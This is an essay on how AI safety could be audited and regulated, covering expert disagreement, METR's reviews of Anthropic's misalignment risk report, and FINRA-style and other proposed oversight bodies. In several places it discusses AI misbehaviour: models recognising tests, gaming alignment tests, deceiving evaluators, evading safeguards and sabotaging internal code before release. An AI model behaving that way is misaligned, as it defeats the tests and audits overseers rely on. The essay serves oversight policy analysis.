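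### Who is qualified to audit AI in California?

Opponents of California's AB 1405 mainly argued that there was no AI auditing profession. In a letter quoted in an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups called the field "virtually non-existent". They said it lacked comprehensive procedures, rules for auditors' conduct, and the resources to carry out complicated audits. They wanted auditors to have certified expertise, face legal consequences for misconduct, and owe their clients confidentiality.

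That is a fair description of a profession, and the letter is right that AI auditing isn't one yet. But the objection to the bill is partly circular, because few people will train as AI auditors until companies have to hire them, and the same groups opposed a law that would have helped create the occupation. The industry is also divided. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both AB 1405 and SB 813.

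According to an analysis by the Senate Committee on Appropriations, the California Board of Accountancy expected the July 2025 version of the bill to lead to inconsistencies in who could perform the audits and how, and to large differences in what the reports cost. It also expected several agencies to oversee the same auditors, which would make coordination more expensive. The board thought these results would contradict the bill's goals.

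The text it was criticising supports the board's prediction. To enrol, an auditor had to pay a fee and supply contact details, any certificates it held, a description of up to 200 words and a copy of its operating procedure. It did not have to pass an exam or hold any particular qualification. The state expected the scheme to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. The board licenses accountants, so it has an obvious interest in who else may call themselves an auditor, but that doesn't make its prediction wrong. Two enrolled auditors could have examined the same model in very different ways and both have complied.

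### How often do safety researchers agree?

A regulator can rely on a profession only if its members agree on enough to write a standard. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides one of the few measurements of that agreement. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, wanted to know whether AI models could judge research proposals as well as people can, so they first had to measure how well people agreed with one another.

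In one study, an AI model wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The study then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

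| Judgments compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strongly confident, after discussion | 68% |
| The 92 pairs in the final test | 77% |

Across the whole set, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and talking to a colleague did not increase their agreement with the other pair. Agreement was clearly above chance only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion.

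The final test used only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, so the 77% measures agreement on unusually clear cases, not how often AI safety experts agree in general. It is also imprecise. Baig and colleagues could check it on 85 of the 92 pairs, which gives a 95% range of roughly 68% to 86%, and the true range is wider because some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs. A more common measure, which uses only pairs that another researcher had scored in full, gives 83% but covers just 50 pairs.

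The study's design would tend to lower agreement. The researchers had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it, whereas a code committee can spend years on a single rule. Some were also judging work outside their specialism. Experts in older fields disagree about which research looks promising too. When Pier and colleagues (2018) asked 43 medical scientists to review 25 real grant applications, they found almost no agreement between reviewers of the same application. Medicine is still a profession, so this kind of disagreement doesn't show that a field lacks one.

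Choosing research is also different from setting a safety standard. Structural engineers could disagree about which new alloy deserves funding and still agree that a beam must be able to carry more than its expected load. The study does not show whether AI safety researchers share many rules of that kind.

Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to trace 37% of the disagreements to causes that more time and better drafting could mostly remove, such as misreading a proposal or not knowing about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Experiments could settle some of these. But 21% arose because researchers gave different weight to a project's importance, novelty and chances of success. A standards committee would face similar disputes about how to weigh safety against other goals,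 and more expertise would not resolve them.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A regulator needs to know whether a particular model is safe enough. A more direct test of this comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, which has reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of the risks its models pose.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers, among other risks, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument rests on eight claims, one of which is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and direct tests of the new ones. Anthropic's ratings of what each line shows range from "unlikely" to "somewhat unlikely".

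An auditor can multiply two probabilities to estimate audit risk, but AI safety has no accepted rule for combining judgments like these. As with the backup generators, several lines of evidence are worth less if one fault can undermine them all. One possible fault of this kind, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

In October, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low as of July, as Anthropic had said (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's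 methods would have detected a higher risk.

The two groups agreed on the answer but disagreed about what supported it, and the disagreement matters more to a regulator than the agreement. A good actuary who believes an insurer's reserve is large enough will still refuse to sign off on it if they think the calculation proves nothing. The reassurance METR did offer also weakens every time someone trains a more capable model.

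The October review doesn't show that experts in general consider Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Three people at one organisation wrote it, they relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, and they describe their work as relatively lightweight. An accountant can at least consult a legal definition of a material error, but the reviewers had no outside standard of adequacy, so another competent group might have set a different threshold.

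Anthropic had the right to veto or censor the review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing, and that they adjusted some wording after its comments but did not change their conclusions. That compares well with Deloitte's favourable review of Arthur Andersen. But the outcome depended heavily on Anthropic's goodwill, since no law or professional rule would have stopped it from suppressing the criticism.

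A second review, with much more access to private data, reached a similarly split verdict on a different danger, that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage the risks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had written the threshold itself, and experts who had seen extensive evidence still could not agree with the company on whether the models had crossed it. Reviews of this kind can at least improve a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

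Some evaluators doubt that they are ready to certify anything. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says it has no settled methods of measurement. Companies report their models' scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests. Cotra argues that the field can't yet properly discuss safety standards because it has no shared understanding of how large the risk is now, what companies are doing about it and how well that works.

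Cotra proposes that outside investigators spend less effort verifying companies' claims and more producing evidence, and that they publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy what works, scientists outside the industry could join in, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. This would build the shared body of knowledge that is the first mark of a profession. Cotra admits that companies' need to protect their secrets limits what investigators can publish. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it published its methods but withheld its prompts and code.

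### Older professions also started early

Supporters of an AI safety profession can reply that no profession waited for its science to be settled. Parliament created a register of qualified British doctors in 1858, before most of them accepted that germs cause disease. In 1933 Congress required companies that sold new securities to publish audited accounts, but American accountants did not formally adopt "generally accepted auditing standards" until 1948. Engineers wrote the boiler code half a century before they could estimate how likely a beam was to fail. In each case the institutions came first and helped produce the knowledge, and Sharma expects the same to happen with AI.

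These examples are good evidence that it isn't too soon to found a profession, but they are less useful to a regulator deciding whether to accept its judgments now. A patient in 1858 could check that a doctor was on the register, but registered doctors did not necessarily wash their hands. The early professions also learned from frequent and visible failures, such as burst boilers and bankrupt companies. AI safety researchers can learn in the same way from smaller incidents, provided companies disclose them, but they can't wait for a series of catastrophes to find out which precautions work.

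Governments sometimes wrote the rules themselves while a profession was still learning. In Massachusetts, a state board that included people from the trade wrote the boiler rules years before the engineers' society had a code.

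## How do the proposed AI standards bodies compare with the older models?

Most people who proposed an AI standards body in 2026 modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. FINRA governs both firms and the people who work for them, so it seems to suit an industry with a few large companies and no settled profession.

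### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit corporation, but firms that sell shares to the American public generally have to join it. About 3,200 firms belong, and they employ more than 600,000 registered brokers.

Membership was not always compulsory. Congress authorised brokers' associations in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), started the next year. A firm could stay out, but members could deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so staying out was expensive. Later, brokers could choose direct supervision by the SEC instead, until Congress ended that option in 1983. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated the exchange's member firms.

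FINRA's members pay it fees that depend mainly on their revenue, how many brokers they employ and how much they trade, and it gets no tax money. Its 22 board seats go to 11 public members, 10 industry members and the chief executive. Firms elect seven of the industry members, in separate votes for small, medium and large firms, so the biggest firms can't take all seven.

To change a rule, FINRA files a proposal with the SEC, which publishes it for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve the rule or start a longer review, and the process can take up to 240 days. If the SEC misses the deadline, the rule counts as approved. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules.

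One of these rules sets an acceptable level of risk. The Federal Reserve usually requires a customer who buys $10,000 of shares partly with borrowed money to put up at least half. After that, FINRA requires the customer's stake to be at least 25% of the shares' value. If the customer borrowed $5,000 and the shares fall to $6,500, the stake is $1,500, or about 23%, and the customer must add money or let the firm sell shares. FINRA has a lot of evidence on whether 25% is sensible, because prices change daily and many people borrow.

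FINRA's examiners inspect firms, and its enforcement staff bring cases before a panel, usually a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry. The loser can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. In 2021 the trading app Robinhood agreed to pay about $70 million, FINRA's largest penalty, over misleading information and outages. FINRA can also bar a broker or expel a firm. Expulsion usually ends a firm's business because the law doesn't let it operate without belonging to FINRA. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably may not expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

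NASD's worst failure came to light in 1994. Two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers on its Nasdaq market almost never quoted odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares. A dealer might buy at $10 and sell at $10.25, but not at $10.125. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares at those prices lost $250 to the dealer, but would have lost only $125 if the prices had been one-eighth apart. In 1996 the SEC censured NASD for failing to police its dealers, some of whom had great influence over it. NASD had to give outsiders more power on its board and spend another $100 million on enforcement.

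The self-regulator missed a practice that cost its members' customers money, and correcting it took outside researchers and a public agency. The SEC's power over FINRA is the part of the model that appears least consistently in the AI proposals.

### Hassabis's Frontier AI Standards Body

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published the best-known proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. He wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on FINRA or a similar partnership under federal oversight. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests.

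The body would first choose a set of benchmarks. Any model that scored above certain thresholds on them would count as "Frontier-class", wherever it came from and whether or not its developer let people download it. Start-up and university models that scored below the thresholds would be exempt.

Developers of frontier models would then share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the US national laboratories to test whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or get around its safeguards. At first the developers would help design the tests, which the body might update every quarter. Later the body would write secret tests, so that nobody could train a model to do well on them.

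Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. That would be a stronger power than FINRA has over its members' products, since brokers don't submit each new service for a safety test.

Somebody has to decide what test score counts as a pass, and Hassabis doesn't say who would decide or how. He writes that technologists alone should not settle the larger economic and philosophical questions that AI raises. Where to set the pass mark is partly such a question, but his plan seems to leave it to a body he describes as "technically focused".

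The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough. Competitors who agree to slow down would normally risk an antitrust suit, so a government official would probably have to authorise it. Compulsory tests would probably need government authorisation too, because under the 1936 coal case Congress can't let a few large companies decide whether their rivals may sell a product.

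In Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier argues that such a body is worth considering because existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of the most capable models or judging the companies' safeguards.

### The Treasury's version

Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) says the plan would create an independent regulator to vet the safety of models with industry input.

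Nobody has published enough detail to say how independent the proposed AI standards body would be. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says it would report to a Treasury official and objects that the president could dismiss this official at will. The SEC, which supervises FINRA, has several commissioners who vote in public, although the president can now probably dismiss them too. The Treasury also has less experience than the SEC in reviewing a private body's rules.

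*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies and officials never agreed on a public supervisor. A draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the companies' hopes for a body under federal oversight stalled with it.

### A FINRA without an SEC

The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed the work on the body on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

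Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No outlet appears to have reported a launch by early December.

According to Stan, the Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has said what it could do to a company that broke its rules. The companies say they are copying FINRA, but the Authority would have no equivalent of the SEC, which approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its punishments, and no law would require companies to join, as brokers must. A member that disliked a standard could presumably resign and keep releasing models.

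Firms can still face some pressure to join a voluntary body. NASD operated without compulsory membership for decades because firms that stayed out lost their discounts. Large customers or insurers could create a similar incentive for AI companies by dealing only with members, but the reports mention no such plan.

The White House has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves but has not set up a body to supervise them. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the pact calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. It mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Anthropic's head, Amodei, signed the pact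 but said it was only "a start".

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* notes that the pact also encourages the companies to meet regularly to agree on standards. The article predicts that Jay Clayton, the head of a new federal task force on AI, will implicitly approve an industry body. Clayton knows the model well from overseeing FINRA as chair of the SEC.

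*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October. It then had 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents, but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Unless that changes, the Authority could open before the government has decided whether anyone will supervise it.

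### Gadinis's board on the accounting model

Gadinis thinks the companies have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. One of his examples is Microsoft, where a committee has reviewed more than 1,900 sensitive uses of AI since 2019 and once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. He thinks the industry still lacks a written standard that the leading developers must meet, and independent auditors to check that they do.

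Gadinis's model is the IASB, whose members gave up their ties to audit firms and whose public overseers cannot veto its standards. An AI board of this kind could keep the president from influencing its standards, which Gadinis considers essential now that almost every federal agency answers to the White House.

This design addresses capture better than the companies' own Authority does, but it needs more help from governments than he suggests. By his own account, the accountants' associations gave up control of the international standards because the SEC refused to recognise the standards until they did. Companies in more than 140 jurisdictions follow the IASB's standards because the law requires them to. Nobody has yet put that kind of pressure on AI companies, and he wants to avoid the US officials who could.

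For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act mostly follows older European product safety laws. His further claim that the Act copied the companies' internal systems almost intact is therefore an overstatement, at least for those systems.

### An oversight body for AI auditors

A board that writes standards still needs somebody to check that auditors apply them properly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., January 2026) concentrates on this problem. It proposes giving outside auditors deep access to a developer's private information so that they can verify the developer's claims about safety and security. It also proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous checking that would work even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors.

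A body like the PCAOB could then register these auditors, inspect their work and punish careless ones. Illinois could use such a body for the annual audits it now requires.

A higher assurance level means more confidence in what the auditor reports, but it doesn't mean a stricter limit on danger.

### Private regulators that compete

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, first proposed a market in regulation in 2019. In the later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government chooses the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses private regulators, who compete to find the best way to achieve those outcomes. Every company covered by the law must hire one of these regulators. The government can withdraw a regulator's licence if the regulator's clients keep missing the target.

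Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a looser plan, in which the government also licenses private bodies but developers choose whether to sign up. Developers that earn a certificate gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. California's SB 813 began as a similar plan but ended with hardly any legal protection.

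Competition could help private regulators keep up with the technology, because slow ones would lose clients. But strict ones might lose clients too, as credit rating agencies feared they would before 2008. Hadfield and Clark propose that the government measure results, so that a lenient regulator would eventually lose its licence. This works for car accidents, which happen often enough to compare regulators' records. For a catastrophe that might happen once in a thousand years, lenient and strict regulators would probably have identical records.

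### A clearinghouse for warnings

The Federation of American Scientists proposed a more modest plan in its 2024 memo *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety*. Developers would have to report any dangerous AI abilities their tests found to a federal office, which would sort the reports and pass them to the agencies that could prepare a defence. If a new model proved good at attacking power grids, for example, the people who protect the grid would hear about it before the public did.

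A clearinghouse doesn't set standards or stop releases, so it doesn't have to decide how much risk is acceptable. It is useful mainly because it could start work while people are still arguing about that decision, and because a later standard setter could learn from its reports.

### A federal agency that can block a model

The strongest proposals would give the final decision to the government. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlines a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. The law might also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

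By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
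- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

The usual objection to a government agency is that the government can't hire enough people who understand the technology. Gadinis adds that an agency under the president's control could block or approve models for political reasons. President Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The suspicion is reasonable because a company that already employs hundreds of safety staff can bear new rules more easily than a small competitor. But Amodei's plan would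 also let officials stop Anthropic from training a model, which a company trying to capture its regulator would be unlikely to request.

### The designs side by side

In the table, "open" means that the answer isn't in the published accounts of the design. The entries for the two designs based on accounting assume that both would copy the accounting model's funding and supervision.

| Design | Who writes the standard | Who pays | Who inspects | Who can overrule it | What failure costs | Who decides how much risk is tolerable |
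|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA | Member firms | FINRA | The SEC | Fines, or exclusion from the industry | FINRA, with the SEC's approval |
| Frontier AI Standards Body | The body itself | Mostly AI companies | The body, with federal agencies | A federal overseer, not named | Nothing at first, then access to the US market | Open |
| Treasury's version | A new regulator, with industry input | Open | The regulator | Reportedly a Treasury official | Open | Open |
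| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The companies' body | Open | Auditors that it certifies | Nobody in government | Open | Open |
| Accounting-style board | Independent full-time experts | A foundation | Independent auditors | Any government that declines to adopt the standard | Open | The board |
| PCAOB-style oversight | The oversight body, for audits only | Companies, through a compulsory fee | Private auditors, whom the body inspects | A federal agency | A careless auditor can lose its registration | Open |
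| Hadfield and Clark's market | Competing private regulators | AI companies | The private regulators | The government, by withdrawing a licence | The regulator can lose its licence | The government |
| Ball's certifiers | Competing private bodies | AI companies | The private bodies | The government, by withdrawing a licence | Protection from some lawsuits | Mostly the private bodies |
| Clearinghouse | Nobody | Taxpayers | Nobody | Does not arise | Open | Nobody |
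| Federal agency | Mostly the agency | Taxpayers | The agency's evaluators | The president, Congress and the courts | A blocked model | The agency |

The last two columns have the most gaps. On tolerable risk, even some of the filled cells show who would decide but not how. The older systems usually have an answer, even if nobody consulted the public. Insurance commissioners told American life insurers to average the worst 30% of scenarios, and engineers wrote a target for β into their code. Only Hadfield and Clark plainly give the decision on tolerable risk to an elected government and the rest of the work to experts. The German judges in the Kalkar case described the reactor law the same way.

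Some of the gaps exist because the Treasury and the three companies have not published their plans, and they may still fill those gaps. The gap in Hassabis's plan is harder to excuse, because the plan makes a test compulsory without setting a pass mark and so does not yet amount to a rule.

### Can the companies pay without gaining control?

The most detailed criticism of the FINRA model is *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations and the Brookings Institution. Two of them used to be senior AI officials in the US government. All three think such a body could work but its funding could ruin it. They compare companies that pay for their own evaluation to the banks that paid for credit ratings.

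FINRA's defence is that public members must outnumber industry members on its board. Nguyen and colleagues reply that public members can gradually develop conflicts of interest too, and propose splitting the work three ways. Funders outside the industry would pay the people who define "safe". The companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Organisations with a record of serving the public, such as the research institute RAND working with a civil liberties group, would do the evaluations.

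The division is sensible, but the proposal doesn't specify where the neutral money would come from. Congress could provide it but then threaten to withdraw it. A compulsory fee like FASB's would solve most of the problem without a new source of money.

The small number of AI companies makes voluntary funding especially risky. If six companies equally shared a standards body's $300 million annual budget, one company threatening to leave would put $50 million at stake. If 3,000 firms shared it equally, the same threat would put $100,000 at stake. FINRA's members are far from equal in size, but it can still afford to lose almost any of them.

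The Council on Foreign Relations article also attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and independent board. It suggests that an AI body start with the six companies that signed the White House pact, then add banks and hospitals that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These added groups could object publicly or appeal to a government overseer if the body rejected their advice. Banks and hospitals might be the most useful additions, because they suffer when a model fails and can afford to send people to meetings.

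### Access to models before and after release

An independent evaluator can judge only what a company lets it see. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies currently grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under confidentiality agreements. They would tie access to funding in multi-year contracts, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either one. The contracts would also cover unreleased models that a company uses internally.

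The FINRA-style plans provide weak oversight of models used inside companies before release. Under Hassabis's plan, the review begins up to 30 days before release. A company could already have used the model to write company code for six months, and if the model were trying to sabotage that code, the test would come too late. The evaluators whom Amodei and the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could examine the model earlier.

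More access creates a security problem that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and its findings could be dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing simple ratings, giving the detailed findings to the company, and keeping descriptions of dangerous abilities classified. The public would then have to trust the ratings without seeing most of the evidence, which is another reason not to let the companies fund whoever defines the ratings.

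### Is the science ready for a pass mark?

Nguyen and colleagues write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate can go out of date when the company changes the model.

Even a perfect score leaves considerable doubt. If a body runs 1,000 independent trials and the model never tries to evade its safeguards, the body can be 95% confident only that the true rate of attempts is below about 3 in 1,000. If people gave the model 100 million similar tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 300,000 attempts daily. Whether that many would be tolerable depends on what each could lead to, which more trials would not show. The results are also unreliable for a model that can recognise a test.

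Similarly, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a blueprint for federal AI law relies on evaluation methods, measurements of loss of control and certified assessors that don't exist yet and will take several years to put in place.

Supporters can answer that the body would develop the methods as it went along, which is roughly why Hassabis proposes making the tests voluntary at first. Nguyen and colleagues want the body to say openly that its early results are provisional. They also want it to certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model on one day. Such a certification would stay useful longer than a benchmark score, but it could have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no acceptable level of risk.

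### Lessons from finance

Both supporters and critics of self-regulation point to finance. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, Steele (2026) allows self-regulatory organisations a narrow role but argues that they can't replace public oversight.

The 2008 crisis offers some support for this, especially where schemes are voluntary. From 2004 the SEC supervised the five largest American investment banks under a programme they could join or leave as they chose. By the end of September 2008, one had gone bankrupt and two had agreed to sell themselves to larger banks. The SEC's chair, Christopher Cox, closed the programme and said it was now clear that "voluntary regulation does not work". The banks might also have failed under compulsory rules, as some banks with stricter regulators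 did. But a supervisor has little power to make banks hold more capital while profits are high if they can leave the programme.

Stan mentions other critics, including Bill Gates, who said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The best reply is that the companies can start now, while Congress may take years, and that outside auditors are better than none. FINRA's predecessor also operated long before Congress made membership compulsory, but under a 1938 law that already gave the SEC authority over it. Its history therefore does not support the plan that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly have.

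### Can a committee keep up with AI?

Private bodies can be slow. FASB spent ten years on its lease standard. A boiler code changes faster, every two years, but an AI standard on either timetable could be obsolete before anyone had to follow it. Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would also take 18 months to come into effect.

Hassabis's quarterly updates would be much faster, but they would be hard to reconcile with public oversight. If each new set of tests needed approval as FINRA's rules do, a full review could take 240 days, and the tests would be two versions out of date by the end. If the updates needed no approval, the body could make the tests easier without any official's agreement.

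FINRA's two-speed procedure is a partial answer. The supervisor could approve the acceptable level of risk in advance and let new tests for it take effect at once unless it suspended them. A new test for help with biological weapons would then be a technical change, while a higher pass rate for dangerous requests would need a vote. The supervisor would still need staff who could tell when a supposedly technical change altered the level of risk. None of the FINRA-style proposals explains how the supervisor would find these people, and the companies they would be checking are hiring from the same small group.
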